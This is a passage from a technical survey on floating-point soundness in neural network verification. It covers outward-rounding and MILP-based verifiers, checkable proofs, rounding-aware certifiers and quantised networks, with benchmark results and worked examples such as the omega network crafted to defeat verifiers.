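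Jia and Rinard considered a conservative solver more feasible. The solver would use directed rounding and Neumaier and Shcherbina's bounds, and the verifier would build the model with outward rounding, giving "sound and nearly complete verification". They added that such a verifier should state which implementations its results cover, since a Winograd convolution or a 16-bit accelerator would need a different analysis. Others have begun to pursue sound MILP, and Murray cites a paper titled *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*.

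### Verifiers that round outward throughout

Some verifiers used directed rounding long before the omega network, but only in part of the program. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists ERAN, the toolbox that contains DeepPoly and RefinePoly, as sound in floating point "up to the LP solver", and says this soundness can take up to 64 times the running time of ordinary binary32 arithmetic. RefinePoly's false guarantees on the omega network came from the LP solver.

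Tsao and Talbot remove the MILP solver. Their verifier JET, which they presented at a workshop in July 2026, treats the query as a continuous constraint satisfaction problem. Every input and neuron is a variable with a floating-point interval, every operation is a constraint between variables, and the negated property is another constraint. JET repeatedly uses the constraints, each in both directions, to shrink the intervals, always rounding outward.

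For example, the one-neuron network from the first section computes $z=2x-1$ and $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and a counterexample needs $y>0.3$. For $x$ between 0.1 and 0.7, the forward direction gives $z$ between −0.8 and 0.4 and $y$ between 0 and 0.4. The negated property narrows $y$ to between 0.3 and 0.4. Going backwards, $z$ must lie in the same range, so $x$ must lie between 0.65 and 0.7. JET then runs the network on the midpoint, $x=0.675$, and gets $y=0.35$, so the midpoint is a counterexample. If $x$ can only reach 0.6, then $y$ is at most 0.2, so no value of $y$ satisfies the negated property and the network is safe.

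The ReLU encoding here needs no binary variable and no large coefficient that could amplify a tolerance. When the intervals stop shrinking and the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET halves the widest input interval and treats each half separately. It returns "unknown" if it has to give up on a box narrower than $10^{-6}$.

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine queries from a benchmark in the 2025 competition, with a five-minute limit for each. The benchmark encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks with one hidden layer. They switched off the attacks that most tools run before the proof search.

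| Tool | Correct answers | False safe verdicts | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, CPU with directed rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics card | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics card | 0 | 1 | 8 |

JET and NeuralSAT each gave the same answers on the CPU and the graphics card. Tsao and Talbot say that the results demonstrate JET's soundness, but both of JET's answers were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. JET never declared a network safe, so the test did not check any of its guarantees. The argument for its soundness depends on its design, and a mistake in the code could still make it unsound.

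The two PyRAT runs are more informative because they compare a verifier with and without directed rounding. On the graphics card, where PyRAT relies on PyTorch, it wrongly declared two networks safe. On the CPU, with directed rounding, it ran out of time on both, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the time spent constantly switching the processor's rounding mode. Rounding is a plausible cause of the two false verdicts, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the CPU run never reached an answer. Tsao and Talbot didn't trace the false verdicts of α,β-CROWN to a particular rounding step, so a programming error or an unusual setting could also explain them. In the competition, with attacks and a MILP solver switched on, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark.

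They also offer an example of unsoundness in Gurobi, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The example is a nonlinear system of equations with sines and cosines, and Gurobi's solution differs from a guaranteed interval by about $10^{-14}$. This shows that the solution is approximate, whereas a false safe verdict requires the solver to miss a solution completely.

Tsao and Talbot give two likely reasons why JET is slow. It breaks every constraint into pieces with three variables, which turns a weighted sum over hundreds of neurons into a long chain of constraints. Intervals also don't record how neurons depend on each other, so they are often too wide to exclude anything. Splitting the input into smaller boxes helps, but the number of boxes can double with each additional input whose range JET has to halve. Tsao and Talbot plan to replace the plain intervals with representations that keep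 some of these dependencies.

Other work improves the linear solver that a verifier calls. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) derives the precision and tolerance a floating-point simplex solver needs to make the same decisions as an exact one on a given problem. The solver returns either a solution provably within a chosen distance of the optimum or a certified statement that the problem is infeasible or unbounded. It is intended for use in SMT solvers, such as Marabou and NeuralSAT, among other applications, but it was tested on difficult linear programs from another field and not on neural networks. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a verifier that discards a branch only after a check in rational arithmetic, so that a solver's tolerance can no longer determine a verdict. The paper works through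 an example and makes no claims about speed.

Practice has changed less. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, solves its hardest subproblems with Gurobi and calls this "the standard choice for complete verification". Its proofs of soundness and completeness assume that the solver is sound and complete. Replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN made FocusBranch ten times slower on average on its smallest network.

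## Checkable proofs and what they would have caught

Exact arithmetic and safe bounds make the verifier's own calculation more trustworthy. Another approach leaves the fast but fallible verifier largely unchanged and has it record a proof with every "safe" verdict. A smaller, separate program then checks the proof. Anyone can already check a "violated" verdict by running the counterexample through the network, and the proof makes "safe" verdicts checkable too.

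### Bugs, rounding and the attacks

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced such proofs. They argue in their introduction that verification tools are as prone to errors as any other program, and cite Jia and Rinard and a study of bugs in software model checkers. They also argue that rounding errors may lead to a wrong verdict because a verifier repeatedly rewrites a large set of floating-point equations, and cite Jia and Rinard again and the report on the 2021 competition. They do not cite the omega network, although its false verdicts are much further from the truth than those in the search on trained networks.

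Researchers were worried about rounding before either attack. Zombori and colleagues note that the Reluplex team discussed the problem in 2017 but proposed floating point anyway, for speed. Barrett and Katz worked on both Reluplex and the 2022 paper. The remedy, having the tool produce proofs, was already routine among developers of SAT and SMT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied.

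Later papers give the same reasons with different emphasis. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) names implementation bugs and numerical instability, and cites only Jia and Rinard as evidence that floating point compromises soundness. It also gives a reason for proofs that is unrelated to errors. Someone who verifies a whole system containing a network needs results that the system-level tools can check. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to describing the attacks, stating that bugs and imprecision "can be exploited to generate unsound results". The abstract of *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) mentions only bugs as a concern. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025)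 leads with floating-point arithmetic and adds that even the best verifiers occasionally give wrong answers.

Work on checkable proofs therefore did not start with the attacks, and ordinary bugs would have justified it without them. Jia and Rinard's paper supplied the standard evidence that rounding can change a verdict. A second floating-point program will expose most bugs, because it is unlikely to repeat the same mistake, but the checker has to be exact to guard against attacks in which someone designs the weights to exploit rounding.

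### A tree of cases

Each proof is a tree that follows the structure of the search. It branches wherever the search split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf comes with a contradiction.

The one-neuron network from the first section gives a tree with two cases. Class A has the fixed score 0.3, class B has the score $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, and $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If ties count against the network, a counterexample needs $y\ge0.3$. The inactive case is impossible because $y=0$. The active case requires $2x-1-y=0$, but the left side is at most $2\cdot0.6-1-0.3=-0.1$, so this case is impossible too.

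In a larger network the contradiction combines many equations, so the proof includes a weight for each one. The checker adds up the weighted equations and computes the largest value the combined left side can take within the variables' limits. If that value is negative, the case has no solution. The verifier obtains the weights while it runs the simplex method, which only adds multiples of the original equations to one another. The checker doesn't have to find the weights itself, which is the hard part.

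The checker handles small errors in the weights as the safe dual bound does, so most slightly inaccurate weights still pass.

The checker also confirms that the two branches at each split are the two cases of the same ReLU, and that the tree starts from the right query. It must also check lemmas, which are tighter limits that the verifier derived from a ReLU during its search, such as "if this neuron's output cannot exceed 5, neither can its input". Each lemma comes with its own weights and must match a rule from a fixed list.

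A proof checker takes much less code than a verifier, but the proofs can be very long. A single input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but if every safe verdict had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is a major open question in complexity theory. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which could be exponential in the number of neurons.

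### Marabou's first proofs

In the 2022 study, Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They checked four properties of each network, 180 queries in total, and Marabou declared 113 of them safe. The 113 proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases, and the checker rejected 77 of these, about one in 19,000. A proof fails if any of its cases is rejected, so only 97 of the proofs (86%) passed. Most of the 16 that failed had just a few rejected cases, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that its query contained very small coefficients or a similar numerical problem.

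A verdict can be correct even when a case in its proof is rejected, because the weights may be too inaccurate to prove a contradiction that exists. Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 cases to cvc5, an SMT solver with sound arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds to find each one impossible. Marabou's verdicts were therefore correct in those places despite the faulty proofs. SMT solvers are far too slow to verify whole networks, but these cases were much simpler than the original queries. If the SMT solver produces a proof, the verifier can insert it into the tree in place of the rejected one.

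Recording the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than solving the query. The 5.7% figure somewhat understates the slowdown for users who need proofs, because it leaves out any speed lost when Isac and colleagues switched off those of Marabou's methods for tightening limits that did not yet support proofs.

The checker was a C++ program that computed in floating point, so the 97 accepted proofs are not fully rigorous. Isac and colleagues pointed out that the checker needs no division and is therefore more stable than the verifier, but it could still be wrong on a network whose weights were chosen to exploit rounding error.

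### Exact checkers and shorter proofs

In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used fractions of unlimited precision. On five ACAS Xu proofs, the C++ checker took 3 to 15 seconds and the Imandra checker took 5 to 37 minutes, about 150 times as long. They also added a mode that accepts all lemmas without checking them. With a more efficient data structure, that mode took two to three times as long as the C++ checker on four of the proofs and 20 times as long on the fifth. Checking lemmas takes most of the time, so skipping them makes the checker much faster, but it can then miss a false limit on a neuron that entered the proof as a lemma.

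An exact checker can still contain programming errors. Desmartin and colleagues used the theorem prover to show that if a list of weights passes the check in Imarabou, their 2024 version, the corresponding case has no solution. Beyond this "certified core", they proved some of the other properties needed, such as that the splits cover the whole search space, but had not yet certified the entire checker.

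Shorter proofs take less time to check. Verifiers derive many bounds that the final contradictions don't depend on, and the proof minimization algorithms from 2025 remove these. In Isac and colleagues' tests, the best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

PICID, the newest of these tools, combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. It also uses the contradictions to speed up its search. When it closes a case, it works out which earlier splits the contradiction needed and avoids that combination everywhere else. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that SMT solvers already use, so an independent program called Carcara can check them with unlimited precision. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other programs can translate Alethe proofs for established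 theorem provers such as Isabelle/HOL.

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID tests each list of weights before writing it down, and if the test fails, it marks the step as a "hole", meaning an unproved claim. A user therefore has to check for holes as well as for the checker's approval. PICID gave one wrong "safe" verdict in the evaluation, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that could have caused it.

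Few other tools produce proofs. NeuralSAT does, but its proofs are less detailed because its fast incomplete methods are harder to document. Its checker also computes in floating point. PICID's developers could generate NeuralSAT proofs for only one benchmark. A table in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists proof certificates for Marabou but not for α,β-CROWN.

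### The omega network in a checker

The tests in 2022 and 2023 used ACAS Xu networks, which were not designed to make verifiers fail. Working out how a checker would handle the omega network requires a short calculation by hand.

The query asks whether any $x$ between 0 and 1 gets class 1, which means $y_1\ge y_2$. Since $y_1=C$ and $y_2\ge1-2C$, a counterexample needs $C\ge\tfrac13$. Let $h$ be the input of neuron $C$, and $K$ the output of the constant neuron, which is always 1. Then

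$$\omega B-\omega K+1-h=0,\qquad 0\le B\le1,\qquad K=1.$$

If $C$ is inactive, its output is 0, which contradicts $C\ge\tfrac13$, so this half of the proof is correct. If $C$ is active, then $h=C$, so $h$ is at least $\tfrac13$. A verifier that has lost the 1 computes an upper bound of 0 for $h$ and closes this case too, with a weight of 1 on the equation above.

An exact checker recomputes the largest value of the left side for $\omega=2^{54}$:

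$$2^{54}-2^{54}+1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23.$$

This is not negative, so the checker rejects the proof. Other weights would fail too, because the input $x=0.25$ gives $B=1$, $h=1$ and $C=1$, which satisfies every equation and every limit in the active case. Any weighted sum of the equations equals exactly 0 at that point, so its largest value cannot be negative, and no valid proof of this case exists, whatever went wrong in the verifier.

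A checker that uses binary64 may accept the same proof. If it adds the 1 to $2^{54}$ before subtracting $2^{54}$, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is $-\tfrac13$, which looks like a contradiction. If it adds the 1 last, it gets $\tfrac23$ and rejects the proof. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition. A floating-point checker also adds in a fixed order, so an attacker who knows that order could probably build a network for which the verifier produces a false proof and the checker accepts it.

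The verifier may also have lost the 1 earlier, while tightening limits. In that case the proof contains a lemma that $h$ is at most 0 and $C$ is therefore always 0. An exact checker computes the limit itself, gets 1, and rejects the lemma. In the mode that skips checking lemmas, it would set the upper limit of $C$ to 0 as the lemma states, find a contradiction in every case, and accept the proof.

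An exact checker that examines every lemma can still miss an error made during preprocessing, before the proof begins. Marabou first simplifies the query and tightens its limits, and neither the 2022 version nor PICID records a proof of this step. If rounding fixed $C$ at 0 there, the proof would start from a query that already assumes $C=0$. Every later step would then be correct, and Carcara would accept the proof. To catch the error, the checker would have to start from the original weights, or the verifier would have to prove each simplification. Isac and colleagues leave this to future work and note that SMT solver developers have also found it difficult.

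MIPVerify could not have produced a proof of this kind without the solver's weights for each discarded branch. The calculation shows what a proof-producing verifier would have to overcome, and it applies to any tool because it uses only the network and the query.

### Other false verdicts

The same reasoning applies to false verdicts caused by ordinary bugs. The planted counterexamples that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT missed on the average-pooling networks are almost certainly counterexamples in exact arithmetic too. If so, no valid proof can exist for those queries, and an exact checker would reject any claimed proof whether a bug or rounding caused the error. Average pooling is linear, so the equations in such a proof could express it.

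Proof checking would not have caught Marabou's false verdicts on problems with planted counterexamples, because those problems involved a tanh network and two transformers. Isac and colleagues designed their 2022 proofs for piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU and left smooth ones like tanh to later work. PICID supports only the ReLU. Proofs would have been especially useful for Marabou's verdicts on the vision transformers in the 2023 competition, because nobody had a counterexample to test them with.

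### What an accepted proof does not cover

The equations in these proofs describe the real-number network. If a verdict is true for that network but false for the deployed floating-point one, a valid proof can still exist, and an exact checker will accept it.

Take the earlier network that adds 1, 1 and $2^{53}$, subtracts $2^{53}$, and picks class A if the result $s$ exceeds 1. A counterexample needs $s\le1$. Moving every term to one side gives

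$$s-1-1-2^{53}+2^{53}=0,$$

and the largest value of the left side is $1-2=-1$. The checker accepts the proof that the network always picks A, which is true in real arithmetic but false for a binary64 program that starts its sum with $2^{53}$. The order-dependent networks by Szász and colleagues exploit the same gap, as do the altered networks that Murray built against an exact certifier.

The search on trained networks left open which of MIPVerify's 64 verdicts were false for the real-number network, and exact proofs could settle some of these cases. If a checker accepted a complete proof for one of the verdicts, that verdict would be true in real arithmetic, and any misclassification that Jia and Rinard found there would come from rounding in the PyTorch implementation. A rejected proof would be less conclusive, since its weights might merely be inaccurate.

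Running a counterexample tests the deployed network, while checking a proof tests the same network in real arithmetic. A single query can therefore have both a valid proof of safety and a reproducible counterexample. Conversely, Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a counterexample a verifier finds in real arithmetic may not exist in the floating-point implementation, and others have observed this on some of the competition's benchmarks.

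Cordeiro and colleagues, who include Isac and Katz, cite both attack papers for the claim that real-number certificates do not hold for floating-point implementations. They then introduce proof certificates as a way to overcome "some of the challenges" they have described. Proofs address the reliability of the verifier, but not the difference between the real-number network and its floating-point implementation.

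Rounding is only part of that difference. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion of a network into ONNX, the format that verifiers read, as a largely manual process that nobody verifies. The program that runs the network may also change it. Some libraries save time by merging a convolution with the normalisation step that follows it. The merged layer has new, rounded weights that do not appear in the proof.

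## Verifying the floating-point program itself

An accepted proof covers the real-number network, but users run a floating-point program. A few verifiers therefore account for rounding in their proofs. Some bound how far the program's results can differ from the exact ones, while others analyze the program bit by bit. Developers can also avoid most of the problem by running a network that computes in integers.

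### An exact certifier that gives false guarantees

A certifier can compute without any error and still be wrong about the floating-point program. Murray showed this with a certifier that uses exact fractions and a formally verified check. It relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has the Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never changes its output by more than $L\cdot d$. For one layer, the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, is such a constant. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

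Let $m_j(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over class $j$ at the input $x$, and $L_j$ a Lipschitz constant for that lead. The certifier accepts $x$ at the Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every other class $j$,

$$m_j(x)>L_j\,\varepsilon.$$

This certifier is not complete. It leaves some robust images undecided because $L_j$ has to cover the steepest change anywhere in the input space. One might expect this overestimate to absorb rounding errors, as the slack in CROWN's bounds did on the dimmed images.

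Murray tested this by starting from a test image and using an attack to find a nearby image of another class. He bisected the line between the two images until he had a certified image on one side of the boundary and a misclassified one on the other, then moved the certified image outwards as far as it could go and still be certified. He stopped at 30 counterexamples per model and rechecked every pair in exact fractions. The overestimate did not help because the radii were about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$. It is at most $L_j\varepsilon$, so it shrinks with the radius, while the rounding errors stay the same size.

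At ordinary radii the overestimate was large enough on naturally trained models, but Murray's altered networks contain large biases that cancel out, which raise the rounding errors without changing $L_j$. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.3, and the network adds a bias of 1,000,000 and later subtracts it. Binary32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the program stores 1,000,000.3125 and gets back 0.3125.

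A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't solve the problem. With the same bias, the output is 0.25 for an input of 0.28 and 0.3125 for an input of 0.2815, so the output changes by more than forty times as much as the input. Inputs on either side of the rounding threshold, 0.28125, can be even closer together and still produce the same jump.

### Bounding the distance between the program and the function

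Murray still uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network, and separately bounds how far the floating-point program's outputs can differ from the exact outputs at any input within the radius.

His bound starts with a single neuron and the classical error bound for sums, which holds for every order of addition. Let $u$ be the largest relative error of one rounding, such as $2^{-24}$ in binary32. If a program adds up $n$ products $w_iz_i$, each product passes through at most $n$ roundings, one when the program multiplies and the rest when it adds. Apart from a tiny extra term for extremely small products, the error is therefore at most

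$$\gamma_n\sum_i|w_iz_i|,\qquad \gamma_n=(1+u)^n-1\approx nu.$$

The formula allows an error of about 11 for the binary64 sum of $2^{53}$ and ten ones, which is enough to cover a program that loses all ten ones.

The bound then passes through the network layer by layer. Let $r_\ell$ be an upper limit on the length of the exact output vector of layer $\ell$, and $D_\ell$ an upper limit on its distance from the program's vector. For a ReLU network,

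$$r_\ell=\lVert W_\ell\rVert\,r_{\ell-1}+\lVert b_\ell\rVert,\qquad D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell,$$

with $r_0=\lVert x\rVert+\varepsilon$ and $D_0=0$. The factor $\alpha_\ell$ is slightly larger than $\lVert W_\ell\rVert$ and describes how much the layer can stretch an error that it receives. The term $\beta_\ell$ is the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the number of inputs and with $r_{\ell-1}$. The whole calculation assumes that no number overflows, so the certifier first checks two inequalities per layer that rule this out.

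From the last of these limits, Murray derives a bound $E_0$ on the error in the lead at $x$ itself, and a bound $E_\varepsilon$ on the error anywhere within the radius. Writing $\hat m_j$ for the lead that the program computes, every permitted $x'$ satisfies

$$\hat m_j(x')\;\ge\;m_j(x')-E_\varepsilon\;\ge\;m_j(x)-L_j\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat m_j(x)-E_0-L_j\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon.$$

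The certifier accepts $x$ only if the last expression is positive for every $j$. The expression needs two error terms because the Lipschitz step is valid only in real arithmetic. One term accounts for the difference between the program and the exact network at $x$, and the other accounts for the difference at $x'$.

The large biases greatly increase the error allowance. Suppose an output neuron adds 128 inputs of size 1 with weights of 0.1. In binary32 the allowance is about $128\cdot2^{-24}\cdot12.8$, or roughly 0.0001. If a bias raises each input to a million, the allowance rises to about 98. Each lead is the difference between two scores, and the argument crosses between floating-point and real arithmetic twice, so the check fails unless the predicted class leads by several hundred.

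Murray's certifier rejected every counterexample he had found, but on the models with large biases it certified nothing at the standard radii. His search had refuted only 24 of the 9,549 MNIST certificates. Some of the others may well be true, but a worst-case bound cannot distinguish them from the false ones.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, which generative AI wrote under his direction. He compared its real-arithmetic part with the formally verified original on three models and got identical results, but the code that accounts for rounding has no verified version to compare against.

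### The cost of the extra margin

A stricter check certifies fewer inputs, and Murray measured this reduction on six fully connected binary32 networks. He used the three familiar image sets, two versions of EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), and HIGGS (particle-physics measurements).

| Data set | Radius | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified with worst-case bound | Certified with binary64 measurements |
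|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The last column uses a measurement that can be made before deployment. Murray also runs the same weights in binary64 and measures the difference between the two sets of hidden values at $x$. Adding the binary64 run's worst-case error, which is about half a billion times smaller than binary32's, gives a guaranteed bound on the binary32 error at $x$. This bound replaces the worst case only at $x$, since nobody can measure every other input within the radius. But the binary64 run also shows how large the hidden values actually are, which tightens the bound for the whole region.

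CIFAR-10 lost far more certificates than the other sets. Murray points to the ratio of the input vector's length to the radius, which is about 207 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on the 62-class EMNIST set. Network size is not the cause, because the network for that EMNIST set has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 percentage points. Rounding error grows with the size of the inputs, while the real-arithmetic requirement $L_j\varepsilon$ grows with the radius, so certificates for small perturbations of large inputs are affected most. Width matters less. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 points, and the measurements reduced it to 1.4 points or less.

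The number format matters more than either. The stricter check certified exactly the same inputs as the real-arithmetic one in binary64, but it certified none in binary16. A neuron with 3,072 inputs, as in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, has $nu=1.5$ in binary16, so the error bound exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the terms being added.

Computing the spectral norms takes between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes per model, and certifying one input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The norm calculation also has to be sound, since a norm that is too small gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small. The earlier certifier computed the norms in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray computes them in binary64 and adds a proven allowance for the rounding, which takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

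### The comparison with ERAN

Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, the graphics-card version of DeepPoly in the ERAN toolbox. GPUPoly has one setting for binary64 networks and another for binary32 networks, but ERAN's interface always selects the binary64 setting. A user who verifies a binary32 network through that interface therefore receives a guarantee about a binary64 run of the same weights. Murray had to modify the interface to use the binary32 setting.

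That setting also calculates in binary32, and on four of the five models its rounding errors build up until the bounds prove almost nothing. Murray therefore tested a less strict variant as well, which calculates in binary64 but widens every product by a binary32 rounding error. It allows too little for rounding error in the additions, so it isn't sound for binary32 and probably certifies too many images. The table gives the share of test images that each method both certified and classified correctly.

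| Data set | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, binary32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, binary32, generous variant | GPUPoly, binary32, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
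| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more than Murray's method in real arithmetic but far less when both account for binary32 rounding. Murray attributes this to GPUPoly widening every product to allow for rounding error, which compounds through the depth and width of the network, while his method adds one term to the final margin.

Murray's method certifies a Euclidean ball, whereas GPUPoly limits each pixel separately. Murray gave GPUPoly a box that fits inside the ball, which makes its task easier. But he ran the comparison himself, and all of the networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours his method. A network without such training could have a much larger Lipschitz constant and get far fewer certificates.

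### Rounding inside a MILP

Neither tool in that comparison is complete, since both may leave a query undecided. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep the exact search of a tool like MIPVerify while also modeling the network's rounding. Its tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the floating-point network with a network of real-number intervals that accounts for the rounding, then uses an exact MILP formulation to check robustness for the whole interval network.

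A simple version of this idea changes only the equation for each neuron's input in the usual model. The verifier replaces it with two inequalities, as it would to cover rounded coefficients, but makes the allowance between them large enough for every rounding error the program can make in that neuron. The four ReLU inequalities stay as they are, because a ReLU does not round. Every result the program can produce is then a solution of the model, so if the model has no counterexample, the program has none either. In the one-neuron network from the first section, with a radius of 0.2, the neuron's output can reach only 0.2 and a counterexample needs more than 0.3, so a binary32 allowance of less than a millionth doesn't change the verdict.

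The allowance also grows with the weights. In the omega network with $\omega=2^{54}$, the sum has three terms, two of them of size $2^{54}$, which gives a binary64 allowance of about 12. The critical neuron's input at $x=0.25$ can then lie between about −11 and 13. Adding 13 to $2^{54}$ gives $2^{54}+12$ after rounding, so a solver that rounds away the 1 in the original model would keep most of this larger constant. The original trick would therefore be harder to use against the wider model.

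Even with an exact formulation, a verifier that uses an ordinary floating-point solver still needs safe bounds or exact arithmetic to make the answer "infeasible" reliable. The method also loses some completeness, because a solution of the widened model may combine rounding errors that no actual run produces. In that case, the verifier can neither confirm a counterexample nor prove safety.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. Murray notes that they evaluated it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his. Each image has 49 pixels instead of 784, so the tests are weak evidence of how long the search would take on the networks in the attacks.

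### Checking the C code bit by bit

A software verifier can reproduce the rounding instead of bounding it. These tools check programs in languages like C, and many translate the program into a logical formula over the bits of its variables. A binary32 addition then becomes a circuit that rounds exactly as the processor does. The tool uses a solver to check whether any input violates a condition the programmer wrote into the code.

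Manino and colleagues tested how well this works on neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The condition holds in 450 programs and fails in 462, which discourages guessing. The complete-network programs come from converters that turn a trained network into plain C for microcontrollers, so the verifier checks code that a device could run.

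They established the right answers in several ways. A function with one binary32 input has only about four billion possible inputs, so they tested them all. For other programs, they constructed the network so that the answer was known in advance. One group of these programs encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, and the condition being checked fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

In one of these constructions, for networks that use SoftSign, Manino and colleagues compute the worst case by running a single extreme input. This is valid only if a larger input never gives a smaller output, but their own SoftSign example shows that it can in binary32. A condition set exactly at the computed worst case could therefore fail for some other input by a rounding error, unless the threshold includes a small margin.

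Eight software verifiers ran on the benchmark with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition. On average, a tool gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for about 86%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. These averages combine false guarantees with false alarms, and results varied widely between tools. Manino and colleagues conclude that the verifiers cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time.

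Verification is difficult partly because a C program doesn't fully determine its results. Activation functions such as tanh call the standard mathematical library, and different versions of that library may round differently. Manino and colleagues supplied the verifiers with explicit code for these functions from two libraries, but the results barely improved. ReLU networks avoid this problem because they need only addition, multiplication and comparison.

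The tools are improving, partly because of the benchmark. Most of them did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the benchmark's first version came out. The new version had a smaller effect, and it has been part of the official test set of the software verification competition since 2026.

### Networks that compute in integers

Quantisation replaces a network's floating-point numbers with small integers. Developers mainly use it to save memory and power, but it also removes most of the rounding that causes a verifier and a program to disagree. A typical quantised layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds the products in a 32-bit integer. Each product has a magnitude of at most 32,640, so the total cannot overflow with fewer than about 65,000 inputs. Integer addition gives the same result in every order, so such a sum cannot contain a switch that depends on the order of additions.

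The program still rounds once, when it scales the total back to 8 bits. If the total is 40 and the scale is 1/16, the result is 2.5, which one library may round to 2 and another to 3. The verifier must therefore use the same rounding rule as the program, but a single rounding per neuron is much easier to model exactly than hundreds of floating-point additions.

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* formulates verification as an integer linear program and describes its method as sound and complete. It speeds up verification with bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. On image networks quantised with PyTorch, it reports better speed and scalability than earlier methods.

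Binarised networks go further and restrict weights and hidden values to −1 and 1. Each neuron adds up terms that are −1 or 1 and outputs the sign of the total. With 1,000 inputs the total is always even, so the program only has to distinguish 0 from −2. In a MILP, Gurobi's default integrality tolerance of $10^{-5}$ would shift the total by about 0.02 through the inputs and loosen the neuron's own constraint by about 0.01, both far smaller than the gap of 2. A verifier can also use a SAT solver, which avoids floating point.

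Binarised networks are still hard to verify, because almost every neuron is a step function, which the relaxed linear program approximates poorly. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes several attempts to strengthen the relaxation. Han and Gómez derived tighter constraints for a single neuron, and Lubczyk and Neto extended them to pairs of neurons in the same layer. The paper's own method works forward through the layers, starting from the first. Jia and Rinard, who attacked MIPVerify, have also worked on exact verification of binarised networks.

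A guarantee for a quantised network applies only to that network. Quantisation can change some of the original network's predictions, even if training prepared the network for it, so a developer has to verify the integer version that will run. Zombori and colleagues similarly require users to run the changed weights, not the original ones.

### Scale, precision and the order of operations

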